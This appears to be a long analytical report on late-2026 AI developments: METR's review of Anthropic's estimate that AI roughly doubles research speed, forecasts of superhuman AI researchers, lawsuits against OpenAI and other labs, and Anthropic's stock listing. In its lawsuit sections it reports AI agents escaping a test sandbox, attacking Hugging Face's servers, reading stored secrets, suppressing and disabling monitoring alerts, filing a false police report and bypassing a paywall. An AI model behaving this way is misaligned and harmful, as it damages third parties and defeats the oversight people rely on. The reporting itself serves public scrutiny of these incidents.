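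METR had read the private version, which was less definite and gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. From numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

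METR was right about the wording. No one can measure a speed-up of this kind precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so "not yet" suggested a larger gap than the private figures supported. Still, Anthropic believed its estimate was too high, and its public statement was consistent with that belief. Without METR, nobody outside Anthropic would have known about the 1.97. The incident matters mostly because it shows how much readers can miss when a company chooses which version of its estimate to publish.

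Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary for getting the report at all. He thought METR was implying that the hidden case was stronger than the one it could publish, and he backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could let officials see the evidence without revealing it to competitors, which would address Anthropic's stated concern.

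The redacted evidence might not settle the matter, though. METR wrote that much of it "had multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. The evidence probably supports METR's conclusions, since METR drew them from it, but another expert could read it and arrive at a different figure.

Midway through the investigation, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. In September, Anthropic had itself proposed that labs publicly measure three things, one of which was how they allocate computing power.

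### Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration"

The difference between "roughly two" and "less than two" had practical importance because Anthropic had written a factor of two into its own rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, paraphrased the July 2026 wording. In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold has two conditions:

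1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much to AI research.
2. This is plausibly attributable to AI automating that research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In the registration document for its share sale, published the same week as METR's report, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thought it already had. She argued that the threshold's two conditions matched METR's findings that capabilities were progressing about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued.

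METR came close to the same view about an earlier date. Its companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but called it "plausible" that they had already crossed their early warning threshold. These positions are compatible because a warning threshold is supposed to come before the danger.

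It is reasonable to disagree with Cotra. The main AECI estimate is slightly below 2, and its confidence interval extends well to either side. AECI also covers only well-specified tasks, while the threshold concerns capabilities overall. It is also unclear how much of the doubling AI must cause. A factor of 1.7 falls short if AI's own contribution has to reach two, but METR's judgement meets the test almost exactly if overall progress only has to double with AI as a plausible main cause. The word "plausibly" in the second condition favours this looser reading, which supports Cotra.

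The choice of baseline could raise or lower the ratio. METR compared recent progress with the nineteen months from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Cotra said the comparison was with the previous twelve months. Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If AI was already helping noticeably by mid-2025, METR's baseline is too high for this purpose and the true ratio is above 1.9. If Anthropic had a faster stretch early in the period, the ratio against that stretch is lower.

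The first condition also covers progress that Anthropic expects. A company that thinks it may imminently reach a factor of two is close to expecting it, so Anthropic's position is closer to Cotra's than it looks. Anthropic decides when its own threshold has been met, so it can wait for better evidence while people argue over the wording. Pachocki's common limits would need clearer terms than these to bind companies that distrust one another.

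#### Why a doubling means much faster researchers

Cotra then argued that to double the pace of progress, AI would have to make researchers far more than twice as fast. She started with the pace of capabilities progress and worked back to the speedup researchers would need to produce it.

Models become more capable as labs train them with more computing power and as researchers find methods that get more out of the same computing power. Cotra treats capability as the product of the two. Suppose that each contributed half of the growth before the acceleration. If computing power keeps growing at its old pace, each year it still adds half a year's worth of progress at the old rate. To reach two years' worth, better methods have to add the other one and a half, which is three times what they added before. If methods originally contributed two-thirds of the growth, they have to add 2.5 times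 as much as before. Cotra estimated 2.5 to 3 times, but widened the range to 2 to 3 because of uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and AI assistance doesn't create any more of it. Cotra used a simple economic model, known as a Cobb-Douglas function, in which labour and experiments matter equally:

rate of finding better methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

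With computing power held fixed, the rate of finding methods grows with the square root of labour, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much effective labour. A faster lab also uses up its easy ideas sooner. Each further improvement therefore takes more work, so Cotra raised her estimate to about 10 times. She compared this to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside.

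This depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour mattered twice as much as experiments, a speed-up of 2 to 3 would require only about 2.8 to 5.2 times as much labour. Cotra noted that Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about 12 times from internal models, which is close to 10. But METR had warned in May, citing its own research, that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. Cotra is right that doubling labour alone can't double the pace as long as computing power is also needed, but the figure of 10 is closer to an educated guess.

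Her argument also implies that if good ideas get harder to find, AI must add more labour every year just to hold progress at the new, faster pace, because Anthropic can't hire people quickly enough to do it. So the pace is unlikely to stay at double. Progress will slow again unless AI assistance keeps improving quickly.

### Shorter forecasts on 10 November

Cotra warned in the post that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. Four days later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, revised its own timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called the METR report the biggest single reason for the revision.

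The group forecasts when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive, which roughly means AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human team in the world without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected it soonest, gave a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. In November, all six authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

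They started from the 1.7-fold acceleration that METR's figures imply for AI alone, which was about five months ahead of the pace in *AI 2027*. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's own model, the most aggressive one, the chance of AI speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more by November 2026 was under 4%.

METR then tried several methods of forecasting. Assuming that AI's skill at choosing worthwhile experiments would keep improving at its recent rate, with no further acceleration, gave July or September 2027. Extending the trend in how much faster Anthropic's staff said they were working gave mid-2028. METR also ran its existing model many times and kept only the runs in which AI had sped up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date in those runs was February 2027, and it moved later when METR also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May.

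Lifland and colleagues wrote that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors. They listed possible reasons why their earlier model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion. This weakens the February 2027 date, which comes from the same model that had treated the present situation as very unlikely. The other methods avoid that problem, but most of them use Anthropic's figures or METR's analysis of them, so their rough agreement is weaker support than if they had used separate evidence. If METR's estimate turned out to be 1.3, much of the case for revising the forecasts so sharply would disappear.

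The group, whose forecasters were well known, thought companies were not on track to align an AI of this kind. It also used METR's figures to argue for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, a stronger version of what Pachocki would propose in his essay twelve days later.

### OpenAI's figures of 18 November

OpenAI published its own update, *Research acceleration* (2026), four days before the essay. In October its agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the median researcher now used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users as much as $23,000.

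Success rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, which means watching for known signs of trouble. They failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. OpenAI said that humans were still central to AI development.

These figures measure progress better than the agent-workdays that OpenAI reported in September, because they count finished tasks and not just effort, but they still don't measure how much faster OpenAI's research was going. If an agent completes half of its tasks, a person still has to find out which half and do the rest. The tasks that agents can't do may also be the ones that delay all the other work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September post with the same main title, had similarly said that research has many potential bottlenecks,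 so overall progress would probably not keep up with measures of agent activity. The November figures do make METR's result easier to believe, because they show a second lab's agents becoming much more useful for research over the same months.

Neither company had shown that recursive self-improvement was under way. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found Anthropic's systems could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. Researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up a system.

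A single estimate of the speed-up also can't show whether it will grow. If Anthropic worked at 1.9 times its old pace for two years, it would make as much progress as it used to make in 3.8 years. If the multiple doubled in the second year, the total would be 5.7 years. The two paths would look the same after the first year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year, so the faster path remains possible. Anthropic's redactions included the details of METR's bottleneck analysis.

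## 12 to 17 November: California and nonprofit groups sue over AI development

The AI Futures Project used METR's report to argue for an industry-wide pause. Two days later, on 12 November, four nonprofit groups asked a California court to impose something close to a pause on five AI companies. On 16 November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued only OpenAI, in the same court, over the attack on Hugging Face. Both suits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta wants OpenAI to develop its models more safely, while the nonprofits want all five companies to stop developing more capable ones. Bonta's case is probably easier to prove, largely because OpenAI investigated the attack and published much of what it found.

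### What happened at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing research models in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept them off the internet. Agents running on those models escaped and broke into Hugging Face. According to the state's figures in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), about 1,200 agents had used a shared message board, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days.

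The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, which run its live service, and took full control of at least one. They also gained access to credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's own internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from its cybersecurity monitoring tool.

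Perrigo (2026) reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to do this, and that nobody there knew about it for several days. OpenAI says it found out when Hugging Face contacted it.

OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and added seven bullet points about a week later, when Hugging Face published its own report. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI promised to say more after an internal review. On 26 August, it published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which linked to a technical report and to a separate investigation by METR.

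OpenAI also kept a running page of disclosures, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. On that page, the company called the attack the most severe activity of its kind that it had found from its models, and said an internal-only research model had mainly driven it. OpenAI first treated the incident as a security problem but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. That is more worrying, because a stronger sandbox might have contained these agents but wouldn't have changed their tendency to use such strategies.

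Hugging Face didn't sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for complete records of what the models had done and for $100 million worth of computing power, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026).

State officials took a harder line. Fifteen attorneys general, led by Brenna Bird of Iowa, told Altman in early August to preserve all material about the intrusion. They wrote that OpenAI might have broken state and federal law, including consumer-protection law (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). Alabama's Steve Marshall announced a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. Bird and Marshall are Republicans and Bonta is a Democrat,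 so OpenAI was under pressure from both parties well before anyone sued over the attack.

### What California alleges

Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court on Monday 16 November. The defendants are OpenAI Group PBC, which makes ChatGPT, and OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. Bonta announced the suit the day he filed it, though The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) treated his newsletter of 22 November as the announcement.

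Bonta relies on two laws. The Unfair Competition Law bars unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. California's public nuisance law lets the state act against something that endangers the community at large. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers the public in this way because any computer connected to the internet could be the next target.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* objects to the idea of a "rogue" AI. It argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. Calling the agents rogue makes the attack look like an accident that nobody could have planned for, but the state wants the court to focus on decisions that people at OpenAI made.

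One of those decisions was to leave out safeguards. The lawyers say that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases to the public but deliberately omits or removes them during experiments and training. A lab can have a good reason to do this, because testers can't find out whether a model is capable of a cyberattack if it refuses to attempt one. But without those safeguards, everyone else's safety depends entirely on the sandbox and the people watching it, and both failed in July.

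The state also alleges that OpenAI:

- ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources;
- broke its own policies, including the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework calls for;
- misled customers and the public about how well it monitored and contained its models;
- lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, by its own admission to Bonta's office;
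- obstructed the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, end the alleged nuisance and give up profits from the conduct. Bonta also wants OpenAI to repay people and organisations that lost money, and to pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant found responsible (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

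The penalties could be small or very large, depending on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 losses of control once against each defendant, OpenAI would owe $400,000. If it counted every customer who read a misleading assurance, the total could be far larger. Profits are also hard to calculate, because the model mainly responsible for the attack was not on sale. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably affect the company more than any likely fine.

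### Whether OpenAI's assurances were misleading

According to the complaint, OpenAI said that it monitored its models robustly, tested them in sandboxes strong enough to prevent real-world damage, and ran experimental sessions under strict control with constant oversight. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state only has to show that these statements were likely to mislead the public, not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone.

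The claim of constant oversight is the hardest to defend. Hundreds of agents attacked another company for more than two days, and OpenAI learned of it from the victim. Even if the oversight existed and failed on this occasion, a failure lasting that long suggests that nobody was watching the right things.

The claim about sandboxes depends more on dates. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reported that by OpenAI's own account, the company saw models escaping their sandbox in late May and let the evaluation run. If OpenAI called its sandboxes secure before then, it may have believed they were. If it repeated the assurance in June or early July, it had direct evidence to the contrary. After 21 July, and certainly after the August report, a customer who followed the news would have known that the containment had failed. The deception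 claim is therefore strongest for the weeks between late May and 21 July.

Some evidence suggests that executives had heard about poor monitoring even earlier. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces part of a *New York Times* report of 29 September. Two employees had emailed top executives that OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The reporters saw the messages, but only the employees' own account supports their claim that nothing changed afterwards. Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, predicted that the report would be "Exhibit One" in any lawsuit. The emails would help Bonta support the word "knowingly", which he doesn't strictly need for the deception claim but which makes the whole case more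 damaging.

OpenAI's own report also largely supports the claim that the attack was foreseeable. Seeing agents get out of a sandbox is different from expecting hundreds of them to attack another company. But OpenAI knew that these models were good at hacking and, according to the state, had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, so it could easily have made the connection.

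Some of the evidence in the suit is much more recent. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cited a research report, published about a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. That description fits the study of chain-of-thought monitoring that Pachocki and his colleagues published on 10 November. Neither document is much evidence of whether OpenAI misled anyone before July, but both matter because a judge is more likely to order changes if the danger is continuing.

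### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the lawsuit appeared "to single out OpenAI over a challenge" that every major AI lab had identified. He said that since July the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and set up a framework for finding and disclosing further misbehaviour.

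The complaint about being singled out is partly fair. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta had both disclosed cases in which their models hacked real systems during testing, and Bonta sued neither company. But he was acting on the incident that OpenAI itself called its worst. The deception claim concerns what OpenAI told the public about its own safeguards, and other labs' failures don't make those statements more accurate. Bonta's office had also said that it was monitoring the rest of the industry (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), so further suits are possible.

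OpenAI's claim to have been transparent is harder to judge. It published far more than the law obviously required, and it gave Bonta's office the figure of 80 that he now uses against it. But people who wanted to understand the agents' behaviour found OpenAI's report lacking in detail. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that it contained essentially none of the models' verbatim reasoning, unlike METR's report. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

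Both sides could be right. OpenAI was open about the July attack, which was already public knowledge. Bonta wants the details of all the others, which would show whether July was an exceptional failure or just the one that another company noticed.

### The nonprofits want development to stop

Four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business on 12 November: the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they argue that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent continued harm from systems the companies do not fully understand or reliably control.

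Much of their evidence comes from the companies' leaders. Altman said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", and a Google DeepMind paper discussed harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". The most recent item, only two days old, was an amended version of Anthropic's S-1, the registration document for its share sale, in which the company warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The nonprofits agree with these warnings, writing, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

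These statements are not equally strong evidence. Musk was talking about AI in general in 2014, a year before he helped found OpenAI. Amodei's 25% is a personal estimate of how the future of AI will turn out, and it doesn't measure the risk from any particular thing Anthropic is doing. The S-1 is stronger evidence because investors can sue over misleading statements in it, which gives a company good reason to word it carefully. Even so, a warning that a technology could be catastrophic doesn't establish that developing it is an unfair business practice. The leaders could reply that they are trying to reduce the risk, and that it would be greater if less careful developers took over.

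The nonprofits also cite real incidents. OpenAI's agents carried out the Hugging Face attack, tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and accessed an Australian government healthcare database without authorisation. Anthropic's agents made a false report to Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall around vote-count data in Georgia. An order to stop would also bind Google, Meta and SpaceX, whose agents were not involved in these incidents, so the nonprofits have to rely more heavily on general arguments about danger in their case against those three.

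To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, the nonprofit groups, as private plaintiffs, must have lost money or property because of the practice they complain about. Attorney General Bonta can sue on the public's behalf without showing such a loss. Private plaintiffs also can't collect civil penalties, and these groups ask only for an injunction.

OpenAI has already tried one likely defence in an earlier federal case in Hawaii. The plaintiff wrote in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that the company wanted the case dismissed because regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president. That argument would probably have more force against the nonprofits than against California, because judges rarely decide whether a whole industry should be allowed to improve its main product, but they routinely decide whether a company misled its customers.

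If the nonprofits did win, though, all five companies would have to stop at once, so none would fall behind the others. A court order would also protect the companies from antitrust suits about as well as a limit set by law would. Developers outside the case, including those in China, could continue.

### Earlier suits over harm to users

Several states had already sued OpenAI over a different issue, ChatGPT's effect on its users. Florida was the first, on 1 June. PPC Land (2026) reported that Florida's complaint was more than 80 pages long, contained ten counts, named Altman personally, and sought damages and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. According to the Florida Attorney General, Florida prosecutors had also opened a criminal investigation after reading ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025.

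By October at least eight states had sued over ChatGPT. According to Boone, they allege, among other things, that it harmed children, gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or hurt others. OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve it.

| Filed in 2026 | Plaintiffs | Defendants | Who was harmed or at risk, according to the plaintiffs | Systems at issue |
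|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Florida | OpenAI and Altman | ChatGPT users and the public | Released chatbot |
| By October | At least eight states | OpenAI | Children and adults using ChatGPT | Released chatbot |
| 12 November | Four nonprofits | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX | Everyone | Current and future frontier models |
| 16 November | California | OpenAI | Hugging Face, other organisations and the public | Models under test inside OpenAI |

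Florida and California both accuse OpenAI of deception and of creating a public nuisance, but the facts behind their claims hardly overlap. A state that wins a chatbot case might get warnings, age checks or changes to how ChatGPT responds to someone in distress. None of these would have protected Hugging Face, which was attacked by a model that OpenAI hadn't released. Rules written for products can fail to cover an unreleased model entirely, and Constantin noted that Europe's rules might not cover the one that OpenAI blamed.

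The November suits are therefore much closer to Pachocki's subject of what labs should do before they train a more capable model. They also don't depend on the alleged injuries and deaths that make the chatbot cases emotionally powerful. The documented harm at Hugging Face was stolen code and compromised machines, and much of Bonta's argument is about what a future incident could cause.

### Warnings and reassurances as evidence

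In one paragraph of the complaint, Bonta uses both OpenAI's warnings and its reassurances against it. OpenAI had long warned about AI-powered cyberattacks, which helps prove it knew of the danger. It had also told people its safeguards were adequate, which he says was misleading. The nonprofits use only the warnings, and their case would have been weaker if the companies' leaders had kept quiet.

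A lab could try to avoid this by saying less, but Bonta lists OpenAI's lack of transparency among his complaints, and he can subpoena what it doesn't publish. A company that sells shares has to disclose serious risks to investors. Labs would also find it hard to persuade anyone to slow down without explaining why they were worried.

A company's safest course is to describe its safeguards accurately, including how they fail. If it does so consistently, it faces little risk from a claim of deception. It can still be accused of unfair conduct or of creating a nuisance, because a lab that writes that its monitoring is getting worse and then trains a more capable model has documented that it knew about the problem. To answer that claim, it has to change its conduct as well as its statements. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models on 25 September, but Headwaters Wire, citing the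 complaint, reports that the pause ended on 1 October.

The suits could also discourage the research that outsiders most need to see. The report Bonta cited may have been the monitoring study, which OpenAI published on a Tuesday. If so, the state was using it in court by the following Monday. A cautious company lawyer might well advise against publishing the next one. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by protecting research and incident reports from use in lawsuits, but that would also take away some of the best evidence Bonta has.

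Pachocki's essay appeared on 22 November, the same day as Bonta's newsletter, but the shared date doesn't show that one prompted the other. The essay's argument that monitoring has to improve first would be useful to both sets of plaintiffs, but it could also help OpenAI. Pusateri had told reporters that the company wanted to work with Bonta on safety standards "for the entire industry", and six days later Pachocki, its chief scientist, proposed such a standard.

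## Anthropic's stock market listing and the money at stake

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, three days after Bonta sued OpenAI and three days before Pachocki published his essay. The company raised more than any other had in an initial public offering, and its filings showed outsiders in detail what a frontier lab earns, owes and could lose by slowing down. Nothing in the filings connects the listing to the date of the essay. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*, linked the essay to the researchers' alarm about AI progress and covered the listing as a separate story.

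### From the filing to the first day of trading

Anthropic sent regulators a confidential draft of its S-1 in June and filed the document publicly on 26 October. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* says a company must publish its S-1 at least 15 days before its roadshow, the round of meetings in which it pitches the shares to investors. Anthropic began its roadshow on 10 November, exactly 15 days after the public filing.

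The roadshow price range was $70 to $78 a share, which valued Anthropic at up to $1.4 trillion. Michael Parekh (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Puts a Price on Its IPO* that different terms had gone out to banks the night before, and that Anthropic had replaced them within hours with a slightly smaller and cheaper offer. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still gave the $70 to $78 range on 17 November, with 825 million shares for sale. A day later Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83, above the range, and increased the offering to 980 million shares.

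Anthropic's shares opened on the Nasdaq at $111.50, 34% above the offer price (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price but 13% below the opening price. US share indexes hit seven-month lows during the same session (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

Reports of the sum raised differ because the offering grew after the first day. The first 980 million shares, sold at $83 each, raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which brought the total to $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of this, and existing shareholders who sold shares received the rest. Seven companies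 that supply chips or computing power, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares in a private sale at the same price.

Two press reports of Anthropic's valuation probably use different share counts. Newsday's *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), an Associated Press story, put the company's value at $1.5 trillion at the offer price. Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) put it at $1.3 trillion at the close, although the shares had risen to $97 by then. The first valuation implies about 18 billion shares, and the second about 13 billion. The larger count probably includes shares that employees and investors have a right to but don't yet hold. On that count, Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the close.

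### Revenue, costs and computing contracts

Anthropic's business looked healthy in the October filing, which covered the period up to June. *The big takeaways and big questions from Anthropic's S-1* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company was earning more than two dollars for every dollar it spent on computing power. Its adjusted operating margin in the second quarter was 19%, excluding share-based pay, some charitable contributions and the cost of settling authors' copyright claims. It had generated $3.9 billion of free cash flow in six months.

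The first amendment, on 2 November, added third-quarter results. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that revenue reached $17.0 billion, but Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Based on the quarterly figures, revenue growth also slowed, from nearly 150% between the first and second quarters to 47% between the second and third.

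A loss of $567 million is small for a company of this size. The larger risk is what Anthropic has promised to pay for computing power. AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) gives the main figures from the amendment:

- Purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing power and infrastructure.
- About $69.8 billion of this fell due in the twelve months after September.
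- Anthropic expected to incur nearly half of the total before the end of 2030.
- About $213.8 billion depended on conditions not yet met or came with a right to terminate.

If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion a year, slightly less than the payments due in the first twelve months. "Nearly half" by the end of 2030 is roughly $100 billion a year. The company can afford the early payments because it had about $131 billion in hand before the listing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Over a longer period it needs revenue to keep growing quickly, and Kahn pointed out that customers can switch to a rival's model far more easily than Anthropic can leave most of its contracts.

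### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's stock market listing gave outside investors very little power over the company, less than a listing usually does. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

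Outside shareholders therefore couldn't vote to make Anthropic adopt or abandon a limit on its models. Mowshowitz expected the founders to run the company indefinitely, and noted that they and the employees together could overrule the trust. He thought the trust looked like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

The founders' financial interest is smaller than their control suggests. They planned to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). They would still keep about $28 billion between them. A falling share price would reduce what their charities received and make it harder to pay and keep staff, so investors can put pressure on Anthropic by selling, even if they can't outvote anyone.

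### What the filing said about risk

The S-1 devotes 90 pages to risk (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). Besides ordinary business hazards, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Mowshowitz thought the document still played down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most alignment problems as fairly ordinary engineering.

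Mowshowitz also found two statements in it that bear on pacing. The first was that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators on its own, but would do the rest of what Amodei had proposed only if the whole industry did. The second, as he read it, was that Anthropic's core business plan was recursive self-improvement, without which it expected to lose to its rivals. These positions are consistent with each other and with Pachocki's account of OpenAI, as each company says it is pursuing something dangerous because the others are.

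The most significant change between versions concerned Anthropic's own threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the relevant paragraph:

| Filed | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | It had failed to notice one in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
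| 10 November | It had determined that it had met the threshold |

The phrase Cotra discussed in her post was therefore out of date within about a week. Anthropic based its determination on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from its current models. A day earlier, in the safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner saw no contradiction, since the safety document covers a single model, while the determination concerns where Anthropic's research is heading.

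Cotra turned out to be right that, in Anthropic's own terms, the threshold had been met or soon would be. But readers can't check the forecasts behind the determination. Zinner noted that the filing doesn't identify the future models or give an expected date.

Once the threshold is met, Anthropic's policy calls for recording critical AI development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems, and publishing further risk reports. It doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop or slow down. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A commitment to those measures would have to come from an agreement on common limits.

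### Why a filing carries more legal weight than a blog post

Anthropic would have faced much less legal risk if it had announced the same determination in a blog post and got it wrong. Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares can sue over a registration statement that contains an important falsehood or omits something they needed to know. They don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can be liable too, unless they show they checked the document with reasonable care. An investor who sued over a blog post would normally have to show that the company knew the post was wrong or was reckless about whether it was true.

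US law also protects some corporate predictions if the company labels them and adds suitable warnings, but Congress excluded initial public offerings from that protection. Companies going public therefore have good reason to write "may" in front of a forecast, and to remove it once the event has happened. A federal appeals court has allowed investors to sue Alphabet and Facebook for describing risks as hypothetical after they had happened. Anthropic's registration took effect on 18 November, so the company had a legal reason to correct the paragraph before then, whatever prompted the determination.

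The same law makes the long list of risks weaker evidence than it looks. Companies get into trouble for omitting risks, but almost never for listing ones that don't materialise, so their lawyers list every risk they can think of. A warning about human extinction shows investors that Anthropic considers it possible, but gives little indication of how likely Anthropic thinks it is. The statement about the threshold is better evidence because it reports a specific decision Anthropic made.

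Other rules restrict what a company can say about an offering. Before it files publicly, it can't promote the shares to the general public, and regulators can treat publicity that stirs up interest as promotion. Rule 135 allows a bare announcement, and Anthropic used it in June for a notice that gave no price or number of shares. After filing, a company can pitch to investors in meetings, but it has to make written offers through the prospectus, the part of the S-1 meant for buyers. Anthropic repeated this restriction in its announcement of 26 October. Companies usually stay careful about what they say for 25 days after trading begins, because dealers still have to give buyers the prospectus.

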